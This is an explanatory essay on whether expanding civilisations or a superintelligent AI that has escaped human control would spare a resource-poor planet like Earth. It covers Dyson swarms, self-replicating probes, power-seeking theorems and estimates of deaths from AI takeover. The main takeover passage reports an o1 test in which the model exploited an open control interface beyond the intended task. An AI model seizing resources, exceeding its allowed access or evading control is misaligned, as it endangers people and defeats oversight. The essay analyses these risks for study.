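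*Against the Empire* questions whether advanced civilisations would want to expand at all. The astronomer Milan Ćirković contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading and using up resources, with a "city-state", which stays compact and tries to use what it has more efficiently. He argues that natural selection gave living things the urge to spread and leave descendants, and that minds which had moved onto computers would no longer need it. They would care more about computing efficiently, which is harder when signals have to cross a large territory. They also would not soon run short of energy, because fusion turns less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravitational field of a dead star holds at least ten times as much as fusion releases.

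A civilisation that fears tyranny also has a political reason not to build a force large enough to conquer other systems, because that force could turn on its own citizens. Ćirković adds that human history has had countless city-states and no more than two dozen imperial powers, though he considers this his weakest evidence. It is weak partly because counting states ignores their size. A target needs to know how much territory the expanders will cover, and a single empire can cover a great deal.

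Distant resources of any kind are worth little to a city-state, so being poor gives a target no extra protection. Ćirković also allows that a city-state might bring material home from nearby systems without settling them, so a planet a few light years away could lose its resources even to a civilisation that doesn't want an empire.

The mathematician Daniel Vallstrom argues more directly from low value. In his view, each addition to an advanced AI's resources would benefit it less than the one before, until it had no incentive to colonise whole galaxies (reported in Williams, 2023, *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?*). Suppose every tenfold increase in resources brings the same benefit. Going from 1 system to 10 is then worth as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion, and an agent with 10 billion systems gains about a ten-billionth as much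 from one more as an agent with a single system would.

The agent would still take the system for that tiny benefit if it lost even less by doing so. Some goals may also not have diminishing returns. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* allows that value could even rise faster than resources, and an agent that wants as many happy minds as possible has as much use for its billionth planet as for its first. Vallstrom's argument therefore works for agents whose wants level off, and it is hard to know how common they would be.

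Sergey Popov bases a similar conclusion on who makes the decisions. In a 2026 article, which Ivliev summarises, he argues that civilisations will delegate more of their complex choices to AI, and that a rational AI would find large-scale expansion unattractive if its main motives were prestige or romance. This might stop an emperor's conquest for glory, but not the project of Kent's bored undergraduates, who expected a small return from it. Rational advice can rule out expansion that doesn't serve a civilisation's goals, but expansion serves some goals well, and Ivliev replies that insurance against disaster is one of them.

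### Waiting for a colder universe

An agent might also leave a target alone because it plans to use everything later. *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, by Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Ćirković, calls this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. The agent expands early, secures as much matter as it can and then goes dormant until the universe is colder.

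The agent could compute more by waiting because erasing information takes less energy at lower temperatures. Erasing one bit at temperature T uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Under this rule, known as Landauer's limit, halving the temperature doubles the number of erasures a given amount of energy allows. Computations that can be run backwards avoid this minimum, but correcting errors and clearing memory do not. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero and cools as the universe expands, until other radiation sets a floor of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. The present temperature is roughly 10³⁰ times higher than that floor, so the agent could get roughly 10³⁰ times more computation from the same energy by waiting.

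A dormant civilisation can let the stars burn while it waits. An average star loses less than 0.1 per cent of its mass as light over its whole life, and an advanced civilisation could later turn the remaining mass into energy. A dormant civilisation could therefore own a galaxy without visibly changing it.

The long delay benefits a poor target. One sensible time for the agent to start is about 270 billion years from now, when further cooling would no longer reduce the errors it has to correct. The Sun will have died long before that. The planet itself is still not safe, because by the paper's calculation, Earth's mass alone, used in the cold future, could power more computation than burning the entire observable universe today. Earth would be a minute share of the agent's holdings, but the agent has no reason to leave it unused.

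According to the paper, a sleeping agent would leave machines to guard its property, because latecomers could otherwise take it. The machines would stop young civilisations from wasting the stored resources, for instance by banning self-replicating probes that could colonise on a large scale. A young civilisation could live undisturbed on its own planet but would encounter the machines as soon as it tried to spread.

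Whether the agent has any reason to wait is in dispute. The paper mentions that something other than energy, such as a store of highly ordered matter, could be used to erase information. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel developed this point in a published criticism in 2019. They pointed out that today's universe contains vast amounts of matter far from maximum disorder. A computer can transfer its disorder to that matter now, one bit for one bit, and waiting for the universe to cool would not improve that rate. If they are right, the 10³⁰-fold gain from waiting disappears, and an agent that wants to compute has no thermodynamic reason to save resources for later.

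### When one exception is enough

The standard objection to all these explanations is that one unusual civilisation, or one group within a civilisation, could settle the systems that others leave untouched. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* raises this objection against its own hypothesis, and Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) raises it against the idea that advanced civilisations have agreed not to interfere with Earth. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations that assume every settlement will permanently lose interest in expanding.

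The objection is stronger when there are many colonies. If each of a million colonies has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking the pattern, the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000. A colony that broke it could also spread quickly. Growing from one system to 100 billion takes about 36 doublings, or 36 million years at one doubling every million years, although distance would slow the later doublings.

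Explanations based on taste are the most vulnerable to exceptions. A single civilisation that preferred bright stars would settle the systems skipped by those that preferred small ones, and one empire could spread among any number of city-states. The steady states of Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues are also vulnerable, because they assume the same average range and lifetime everywhere. The researchers acknowledge that real settlements would vary and that the fastest expanders would probably dominate.

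Landis's model holds up better, because a third of its colonies already expand and the gaps form anyway. An exceptional colony can fill those gaps only if it passes on its habits, since otherwise its own colonies may stay at home. Human settlers might well fail at this over thousands of years, but machines could copy their goals along with their designs. Wiley estimates that filling the Galaxy would take about 100 billion copies. The cells in a human body go through about 100,000 times as many divisions in a lifetime, yet many people never develop a malignant cancer. He expects careful engineering to do at least as well. If so, a fleet would not decide again at each star whether to continue, and P would be close to 1 for all its descendants.

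A civilisation that breaks the pattern and expands out of curiosity might still fill every gap in the Galaxy without harming anybody. To threaten a poor civilisation, another must both break the pattern and find the planet worth the effort of taking. Fewer civilisations will do both, but if there are enough civilisations, the chance that none does could still be small.

The most direct way to deal with exceptions is for others to stop them. *Against the Empire* mentions a suggestion that efficient city-states might restrain a neighbour that tried to build an empire, and the guards in the aestivation hypothesis would do the same across a whole domain. Neither requires every civilisation to agree if the enforcers are strong enough. However, the target's safety would depend on what the enforcer wanted, and the sleeping agent wants the target's matter in the end.

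## The case that automated expansion takes poor targets too

In the foraging and fishing models, a poor target survives because the agent has a limited number of machines, or because the last harvests use more resources than they yield. Machines that build copies of themselves from local material weaken both protections. They could make C so small that almost no target would be too poor to take.

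### The price of reaching everything

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how much energy a civilisation would need to send probes to every galaxy it could reach. They assume future engineers can copy anything nature does and machines can eventually do any job. A small acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak that makes more acorns, so they think a self-copying machine could weigh as little as 30 grams. Their cautious upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design that would take 500 years to copy itself.

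The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, which the machines build by taking Mercury apart. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. The panels power mines and launchers, which send material into orbit to become more panels, and the new panels speed up the mining. The calculation assumes that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material off the planet, and that each batch takes five years to turn into working panels. Mercury would be gone in about 31 years, with most of it leaving in the last four. The panel area would double about every seven months on average.

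Each probe needs a rocket to slow down when it arrives, and the type of rocket limits how fast the probe can travel. The table shows how long the finished swarm would take to collect enough energy to launch every probe, if each carries a 30-gram machine.

| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
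| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

With the 500-tonne machine, the times rise to between about 900 and 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg think the weakest part of the design is their assumptions about rocket efficiency and the dust between galaxies. If there were ten times as many large dust grains, probes would struggle to get beyond the nearest galaxies. Dust is thicker inside a galaxy, but probes there can travel far more slowly, so collisions would do much less damage.

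Each of Ivliev's 10-kilogram probes needs only about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules to reach 1 per cent of light speed, so Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm could launch one to each of 100 billion stars with less than a tenth of a second's output. Skipping the poorer half of the Galaxy would save an agent a few hundredths of a second of sunlight, which would hardly justify the effort of working out which stars to skip.

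### Whether the journey earns a return

Launching a probe may take little energy, but an investor also has to wait for the return. Suppose the investor wants 3 per cent a year from a star 10 light years away. At 10 per cent of light speed, the probe arrives after 100 years and its first signal gets home 10 years later. By then the project must return about 26 times the original investment. A 10-kilogram probe at that speed carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ joules of kinetic energy, so the project must return the equivalent of about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, which is less than a billionth of what the Sun emits every second.

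At 1 per cent of light speed, the launch takes a hundredth of the energy, but the wait grows to 1,010 years, so the project must return about 9 trillion times the energy put into it. That is still only about 4 × 10²⁶ joules, or roughly what the Sun emits in one second. These sums leave out the resources needed to design the probe and the years its machines need to build an industry, but the margin is large enough to allow for a great deal of both.

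The return would probably be information sent home. Machines at another star could run experiments, design products or search for new entertainments, then transmit the results. Shipping materials is harder. A fast shipment might deliver anything from half to less than a thousandth of the energy used to send it, although a slow one could be much more efficient.

The investor also has to trust machines that nobody at home can supervise. If the machines stop sending results, the investor loses everything, and a 2 per cent chance of this each year would add about two percentage points to the return the investor needs. That risk could stop a private company from launching the probe. But it would not protect a target the probe had already reached, because the target's resources would be just as useful to the machines whether or not they sent their earnings home.

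### Machines that the target pays for

In the prey-choice rule, a predator that takes a poor item loses time it could have spent on a richer one. An agent whose machines copy themselves loses almost no time this way. Suppose it has a billion machines in a system and their number doubles every year. Sending one to the inhabited planet delays the growth of the rest by about a twentieth of a second. That machine can make copies from the planet's rock, and after 30 years it has a billion descendants.

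The agent should still start with the richest asteroids, because when it has only four machines, sending one away delays the others by about five months. But at one doubling a year, four machines become a billion in 28 years. Being last in the queue therefore protects the planet for only decades, whereas an agent with a fixed number of machines might take thousands of years to reach it.

Each target now has to yield only as much as the agent uses to take it. The target supplies the material for the machines and the local star supplies the power, so the agent contributes only one machine and whatever it needs to overcome resistance. In the rule for expanding agents, C loses nearly all of its opportunity cost, so even a very small R can exceed what remains.

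However, the agent must still ration inputs that cannot be copied, such as energy, since a star gives out only so much light. Taking Earth apart would require about 120 times as much energy as taking Mercury apart, because Earth's gravity holds it together more strongly. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions about efficiency, this would use the entire output of a finished swarm for about seven months. An agent that wanted only sunlight would have no reason to do this, since Mercury alone provides enough material to surround the Sun. An agent that could use the rock for billions of years might consider it well worth seven months of output.

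### A theorem about regions an agent does not care about

Frank Tipler, of the Hart–Tipler argument, claimed in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful AI systems would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model partly to answer this claim in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). A convergent instrumental goal is something that agents with very different aims would find useful, such as staying alive or acquiring resources.

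Their universe consists of separate regions, each of which can be in various states. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. An action may use resources, produce new ones or change the state of the region. Resources include technology, so a region can stay out of reach until the agent has built a spaceship. When the agent stops, it gives the final state of each region a score and adds up the scores:

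U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent always chooses the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever state the region ends up in. Suppose humans live in such a region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it may borrow resources but never uses them up, and eventually produces new ones. They prove that every optimal plan takes resources from the human region if two conditions hold. The human region must have a cheap lunch that needs only spare resources, and the resources it produces must make possible a plan for the other regions that scores higher than any the agent could carry out there without taking anything from the human region.

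The proof relies on the human region adding the same score to the total whatever happens to it. A plan that takes nothing from the region can score at most u elsewhere, so any plan that takes something from it and scores more than u elsewhere beats every plan that takes nothing.

Another theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the human region. If the difference between the region's best and worst possible scores is Δ, the agent still takes the region's resources whenever doing so would raise the score elsewhere above u + Δ. In the rule for expanding agents, K is at most Δ.

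The paper illustrates this with a toy universe of bits. Each bit is a 0, a 1 or an X, where X marks a bit the agent has burned. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy, and switching a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. Suppose the agent's region is 0000 and the human region is 1010. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region and does not care about the human region.

If the agent leaves the human region alone, it must burn one of its own bits for every bit it switches, so it ends with two 1s. If it burns all four human bits, it can switch all four of its own, which leaves its region at 1111 and the human region at XXXX.

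An agent can care a great deal about the human region without wanting it to stay as it is, so caring doesn't necessarily save the region. An agent that also likes 1s there will leave at most one 0 in place, whatever the inhabitants were using the 0s for. K measures only the value of the target intact.

An indifferent agent would spare the region humans occupy only if stripping it would use more resources than it yielded. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that this holds even if there are richer resources elsewhere, since the agent can take both. They find it implausible that Earth meets this condition. Each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy on average.

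The living matter on all of Earth's land would hold about 1.5 × 10²² joules, a tiny amount to an agent with a star. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would collect that much in about a tenth of a millisecond. By the investor's standard, this energy would be about 100,000 times what is needed to justify launching the faster probe, but far too little to justify launching the slower one. If the machines are already in the system, the launch no longer matters, and they gain energy as long as harvesting the living matter uses less than the matter contains.

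Similarly, in the model, an indifferent agent will trade with humans only as long as trade brings in more than taking their resources by force.

### How much the theorem proves

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad criticises the family of theorems that includes Benson-Tilsen and Soares's. He says the idea behind them is that many kinds of agents will find power useful for achieving their goals, and so will pursue it. But an agent can find something useful and still not pursue it, because it has better things to do, doesn't notice the opportunity or wants something else more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rule out most of these possibilities by assumption, which limits what their theorem can establish about real expanding agents.

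The theorem doesn't establish how much the agent would take. Any action that produces new resources satisfies it, even taking one useful rock. The agent in the toy universe strips the human region because every bit yields as much energy as the last and it has a use for all of them. On a real planet, the agent would take the easiest material first and might stop when the rest wasn't worth the effort.

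The theorem also requires that the plan for the human region use only spare resources. This rules out opportunity cost, which is what protects poor prey in the foraging model. If all the agent's machines have better work to do, the theorem does not apply. Copying makes it more likely that the agent will eventually have spare machines, but that is an engineering argument, and the theorem simply assumes its conclusion.

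The model also leaves out impatience. Only the final state counts, so an agent that takes Earth's resources after a billion years satisfies the theorem just as well as one that takes them tomorrow. Tipler's claim might therefore hold for a very long time, even for the agent in the model.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that their agent always finds the best plan, which no real system can do, and that their result may have little bearing on what a particular limited system would find. They still expect a sufficiently powerful system to strip a region if it could work out how. Their model also handles other agents only by assuming that the main agent can predict the outcome of its actions. If the inhabitants fight back, a plan to strip their region may use up resources and no longer count as a "cheap lunch".

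### What a race does to the systems it passes through

The agent in that model has no rivals. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, instead modelled many colonies expanding at once, with nobody able to enforce a claim to an empty system, so each system went to whoever arrived first. Colonists land at a system, grow for a while and then launch "seeds" towards other systems, though some seeds die on the way. The colonists may begin with many different goals, but the lineages that spread fastest will eventually occupy the frontier.

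A colony that stays longer can launch more seeds, but it also falls behind. If it stays for s years and its seeds travel a distance x at speed v, its line advances at an average speed of:

x / (s + x/v)

In the following example, with invented numbers, systems are 10 light years apart, seeds travel at 10 per cent of light speed and one seed in 100 survives.

| Years at each system | Seeds launched | Seeds that survive | Average speed (share of light speed) |
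|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 5.0% |
| 60 | 300 | 3 | 6.3% |
| 40 | 100 | 1 | 7.1% |
| 30 | 50 | 0.5 | 7.7% |

Colonists who stay for 100 years multiply quickly, but those who leave after 60 years overtake them, and those who leave after 40 overtake both. Colonists who leave after 30 years are faster still, but each colony leaves fewer than one successor on average, so the line dies out. Hanson shows that at a stable frontier, exactly one seed from each colony survives on average. Colonists there put everything they can into going further, and any who stop to build something lasting fall behind the frontier.

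These colonists want rapid growth from a system, so they may ignore a huge resource that takes a long time to exploit. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind the frontier hurry to catch up and have little interest in slow projects such as surrounding a star with collectors. Each system is therefore only partly used, and a race could leave more resources unused than a single patient agent would.

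When most of the good systems are full, seeds start landing at poorer types of system that earlier colonists ignored. But if no system has unlimited resources and some seeds always die in flight, colonists will not settle where growth is below a certain rate, so some systems stay empty however crowded the region becomes.

Whether a colony would use up an inhabited planet or leave most of it untouched depends on how fast its machines can multiply there. If they double every seven months, as the panels made from Mercury do on average, one more doubling gives the colony twice as many seeds and adds only seven months to a cycle that already takes more than a century. The colony should therefore stay until growth slows, by which time it may have used most of the planet. If each doubling took 50 years, it would leave much sooner. Even a planet with few resources overall could have some material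 that machines can use quickly, since its cities are full of refined metal.

Hanson also allows that slower colonists might follow the first wave and use what it left behind. If they spread at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, they would cover about half as much space in the same time. A planet that the first wave passed over might therefore be spared only until the slower colonists arrived.

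Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that such a race would develop. In Hanson's model, colonies make many short jumps, and selection can favour the hasty in each generation. Probes that fly directly to distant targets could reach everything in two or three generations, so there would be no tendency to waste resources. The original goals would also have little time to change, which would make the founders' intentions much more important. An agent that isn't racing anyone could spare a planet, but it would also have time to use the resources that Hanson's colonists leave behind because they take too long to exploit.

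### Being reached and being stripped

Expansion also requires less motivation when travel takes few resources. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion*, considers a civilisation that has already spread through the roughly 10¹¹ planetary systems of its galaxy. If self-replicating craft allow it to go further using almost no resources, "even the mildest preference for expansion" at any one of those systems is enough for the civilisation to go on to other galaxies. The earlier point about exceptions applies here too, since one could arise at any of these systems.

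Machines that copied their goals faithfully would produce fewer exceptions, and Armstrong and Sandberg note that direct flights would make it easier to keep motives uniform. Olson's argument also applies only to civilisations that have already filled a galaxy, so it gives no reason to think that others would start expanding.

More importantly for a poor target, wanting to go somewhere is different from wanting to take what is there. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* combines the two by assuming that the first expanding civilisation to reach a place owns all the resources there. This is a reasonable simplification for working out where two such civilisations would meet, but it leaves out anyone already living in the places they reach.

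An agent could have good reasons to send machines everywhere and take very little. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a civilisation that fills the universe with "police probes" to stop rivals or its own dissidents from settling there. The civilisation might have no use for the systems it polices, and its probes could stay in them unobtrusively and indefinitely, much like the guards in the aestivation hypothesis.

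Ivliev's agents expand to protect themselves against disaster. He argues that sending backups to other stars is rational whenever:

pV > c

Here p is the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation without backups, V is the value the civilisation places on surviving, and c is the share of its energy budget that the programme would use. If survival is worth one full budget and the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, the civilisation should be willing to use up to a millionth of its budget. Small probes would need far less. A backup needs some energy, a little material and a safe place to stay, and an airless moon can provide all three without disturbing anyone.

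The quiet machines that Ivliev expects would therefore be sparse and use little local material, and they might observe living worlds without landing on them. He also expects their makers to limit copying, because uncontrolled copying would endanger the makers too. Such a limit would restore some of the protection that copying removes, because if an agent allows only 1,000 machines in each system, every machine it sends to an inhabited planet leaves an asteroid unworked.

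These predictions depend on what the agent wants, and the fact that probes need few resources is not evidence of that. Ivliev doubts that every civilisation would stay at home. One that expanded and had no wish to protect living worlds could spread with as few resources as his quiet machines, and it would find the same planets.

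## Whether an advanced AI would spare Earth because sparing it is cheap

An expanding agent may be able to take a poor planet easily, but it also gives up little by leaving the planet alone. If it values the inhabitants even slightly, that value could exceed everything it would gain by taking their resources. The most detailed dispute about this concerns whether an AI that has escaped human control would spare Earth while surrounding the Sun with a Dyson swarm.

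### One part in 2.2 billion

Like Tipler, some people who favour faster AI development expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to leave Earth alone because there are so many resources elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the institute's 2024 essay on the Sun to answer them. He begins with the share of sunlight Earth receives.

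By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance from the Sun, d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius r, intercepts a disc of it with an area of πr². Its share is therefore:

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d²

Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and orbits 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares this share with the wealth of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury goods group LVMH. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he will not send a stranger $77 just because he would hardly miss it.

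An AI that left a gap in its swarm for Earth would have slightly less energy to pursue its goals. It would gain nothing in return unless those goals included something that lives on Earth and needs sunlight. The indifference theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares gives the same result.

Arnault does give money away, but he chooses where it goes. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money long before he got to most of the things he could buy. The analogy shows that great wealth alone does not lead someone to make a particular gift. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI would have a reason to favour Earth, because humanity would have built the AI and supplied most of what it learned from, whereas a stranger has no such connection with Arnault.

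Yudkowsky also has to explain why the AI would want all the sunlight instead of a few gigawatts. His simplest answer is that if a company's AI ran away to the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that persist with hard problems, and his example is o1, a model OpenAI tested in 2024. In one hacking exercise, the server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command that revealed the answer.

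He also argues that if just one of an AI's hundred different goals has no upper limit, the AI will have a use for every extra unit of energy. An easily satisfied AI might also build a more ambitious one to do its work. These arguments are about what developers are likely to build, so they don't rule out a superintelligence with modest goals. But if there were several superintelligences, one that wanted the Sun's whole output could still build the swarm.

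### Harm as a by-product

An AI could kill everyone on Earth without taking anything from the planet. Nate Soares, the institute's president, points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that Earth would freeze if an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors.

Earth might not freeze. The swarm's machines would turn sunlight into heat and have to shed it, so a finished swarm could give off, as infrared, nearly as much energy as the Sun does now. But plants cannot grow on infrared light, and nearly all of humanity's food depends on plants.

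Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied at length to Soares's essay, thinks rapid industrial growth on Earth is a more plausible threat than the swarm. A rough calculation of waste heat supports him. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Industry that released a tenth as much heat would warm the surface by about 7 degrees, because a planet's temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it has to shed. Starting from humanity's present energy use of about 20 terawatts, an AI would reach that level after about nine doublings. This would take between five and six years if its industry doubled every seven months, like the panels made from Mercury.

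A predator in the foraging models leaves its prey unharmed by ignoring it, but an AI that ignored Earth while building a swarm would probably destroy the planet. To spare Earth, the AI would have to act deliberately, for example by leaving a gap in the swarm, keeping its industry off the planet or building shelters. In the rule for expanding agents, C becomes negative, because letting people die saves the AI the effort of protecting them. For the AI to spare Earth, K must therefore outweigh the value of the resources and the effort of protection combined.

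An AI could keep humanity alive with far less energy than the sunlight that reaches Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. If crops turn 1 per cent of the light they receive into food, feeding everyone would take 80 terawatts of light, or about one part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output. An AI could provide this with lamps in sealed shelters and let the oceans boil. Even an AI willing to keep people alive might therefore not preserve the Earth they know.

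### How small a preference would be enough

Christiano's reply turns on how small these costs are. Let s be the share of its resources that the AI gives up by sparing humanity, and let w be the value it places on humanity's survival, as a share of what all its resources are worth to it. If it spares humanity, it ends up with 1 − s + w. If it doesn't, it ends up with 1. It therefore spares humanity when:

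w > s

Here w is K, and s includes both the resources on Earth and those needed to protect people. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Humanity's income is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is about $100. People willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, respecting gods they don't believe in and treating fictional characters well. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would lack a comparable preference about the civilisation that made it.

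In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gives a fuller account of what an AI would lose by sparing people. He thinks most of the loss would come from delay, because the AI might have to slow its expansion while it moved people out of the way. The delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Galaxies drift out of reach over billions of years, so he estimates that even preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people only as uploads, which are working digital copies of their brains, might take about a trillionth.

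Christiano gives several reasons to expect w to be at least this large. A preference that affects a trillionth of an AI's resources would barely affect its performance, so training would do little to remove it. An AI's goals may also be a jumble of many parts. If there were 1,000 independent parts, each with a 1 per cent chance of favouring human survival, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 23,000. Parts that came from the same training would not be independent, so this figure is too low, but the calculation illustrates why he expects messy goals to include some kindness.

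He also argues from the example of humans, the only powerful intelligence anyone has been able to study. Humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures, although evolution did not specifically select for this. One example cannot establish that kindness is common among possible minds, but it makes the claim that kindness is extremely rare harder to defend.

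Whether w > s holds also depends on how w changes as the AI gets richer. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might mildly prefer a universe with humans in it but still prefer to use every star for something else. Greenblatt replied that an AI that cares slightly, in his sense, is willing to give up a billionth of its resources, however large they turn out to be.

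Suppose instead that the AI values humanity's survival as much as one galaxy, however many galaxies it can reach. Earth is then less safe the more galaxies the AI can reach, because it would lose more of them by delaying to spare humanity. If the delay loses it a billionth of the galaxies and it can reach a million, it would lose a thousandth of a galaxy, so it spares humanity. If it can reach 4.1 billion, as Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could, it would lose about four galaxies, so it lets humanity die.

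An impatient AI would lose much more by waiting. If it discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, a month's delay loses it about a quarter of 1 per cent of everything it expects, so it would wait only if w exceeded 1/400. Greenblatt mentions impatience as one way a slight preference could fail, along with a race between AIs in which none can risk pausing. He adds that large organisations rarely get round to very small priorities, and an AI might not either.

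### What the preference would have to be for

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he doubts that this would protect humans. People who want to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and doing so would change nature greatly. An AI that liked certain things about humans might similarly replace humans with something it liked better.

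In *Niceness is unnatural*, Nate Soares argues that human kindness depends on many details of how people developed, and that those details would probably be different in a very different mind. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Not in the way that matters". It warns that an AI that behaves nicely 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice. The book makes a similar point about wonder, joy and love, saying that a future filled with them "doesn't come free" and that developers would have to work for it (quoted in Huntington, 2026).

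In the condition above, w therefore has to measure how much value, by the AI's standards, living people add to whatever else it makes. An AI with enough resources could keep people and build the imitations it prefers elsewhere. But once it had the imitations, keeping the originals might add nothing it valued, and w would then be zero even though the AI started out liking humans.

Christiano thinks this makes ordinary kindness sound stranger than it is. When people try to help another creature and find that it hates the help, they usually try something else. He thinks it is fairly natural for a mind to respect what an existing creature wants. In another exchange with Christiano, Soares said he now found it somewhat more plausible that an AI might keep people alive and alter them to suit its own tastes. Soares still regards that as a terrible outcome.

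Small preferences could also work against humanity. An AI willing to devote a billionth of its resources to a weak preference might act on a slight wish to turn Earth into a data centre, or to perfect it by some standard that leaves no room for people. The outcome depends on the balance of all these preferences, so their number doesn't by itself favour survival.

Much of this depends on how hard alignment (getting an AI to have the aims its developers intend) is. Soares believes that making an AI care even slightly about people in the right way is almost as hard as solving the whole problem. Lawfare's response to the book calls its central thesis unproven, partly because nobody has settled how hard alignment is. If developers can get fairly close to alignment, even a failed attempt would probably leave the AI with a slight concern for people. But an attempt that got that close might also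 have prevented the takeover.

### Who would survive the takeover

All these figures are for an AI that has already taken control. An AI still fighting for control could lose far more by sparing people. If killing most of humanity would raise its chance of success from 90 to 91 per cent, sparing them would mean giving up a hundredth of everything it hoped to gain, which is 10 million times as much as a billionth. A slight preference for sparing people would not change its choice.

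Christiano estimates about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, mostly because AIs might fight each other or a fairly weak AI might need deadly methods to win. He thinks an indifferent AI could also kill people by taking Earth's resources, but considers this less likely.

Greenblatt estimates that if an AI took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15 per cent, and the chance that an AI would actively want to kill everyone, or do something equally bad to them, at about 4 per cent. If expansion does not cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance that it kills everyone. His count of deaths includes people whose minds an AI changes drastically without their consent.

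The figure for industrial expansion combines an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive with a 20 per cent chance that such a motive isn't enough. This gives about a 70 per cent chance that slight motives protect people from the expansion. A reader who replied to him could not put the chance of even a slight motive above 10 to 15 per cent. With the same 20 per cent allowance for failure, protection becomes about 10 per cent likely. The two agree on most of the argument, and nearly all the difference between their estimates comes from their guesses about whether an AI would have even a slight motive to keep people alive.

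Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and speculative, and his estimates have changed. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he later put the chance that an AI would have its own reasons to care enough at about 35 per cent. He put the chance that trade with other powerful agents would supply a motive at about 75 per cent, provided that the AI responded to such offers and nobody made a higher offer for a different outcome. If the two motives were independent and the provisos always held, the chance that at least one applied would be about 84 per cent. If the provisos held only half the time, this would fall to about 59 per cent, so much of his optimism depends on agents that nobody has observed.

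### What trade guarantees

An AI that didn't care about people might still want to trade with them. Those who expect this often cite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

Suppose an AI can make either 1,000 computer chips or 1,000 songs in a day, and a town can make either 1 chip or 10 songs. If they trade two songs for each chip, the town can make 10 songs and swap them for 5 chips, four more than it could have made itself. The AI gives up 5 chips for 10 songs, and in the time it would have needed to make those songs, it can make 10 chips. Both are better off, even though the AI is far more productive at making chips and songs.

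This result compares trading with leaving each other alone. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that it does not rule out one party doing better still by killing the other and taking its property. Suppose the sunlight on the town's fields yields 1 unit of whatever the AI values if people use it, and 1,000 units if the AI's machines use it instead.

| What the AI does | What it gains from the town's sunlight |
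|---|---|
| Leaves the town alone | 0 |
| Trades and gets half the value of what people make | 0.5 |
| Receives everything people make for nothing | 1 |
| Takes the sunlight | 1,000, less the cost of taking it |

Trade would be the better choice only if the AI lost more than 999 units by taking the sunlight, or if people made something worth far more to it than what its machines could make with the same light. Using only a tiny share of the Sun doesn't help people, because the value of their trade shrinks with that share. Trade would supply at most a thousandth of the w needed to justify giving up the sunlight.

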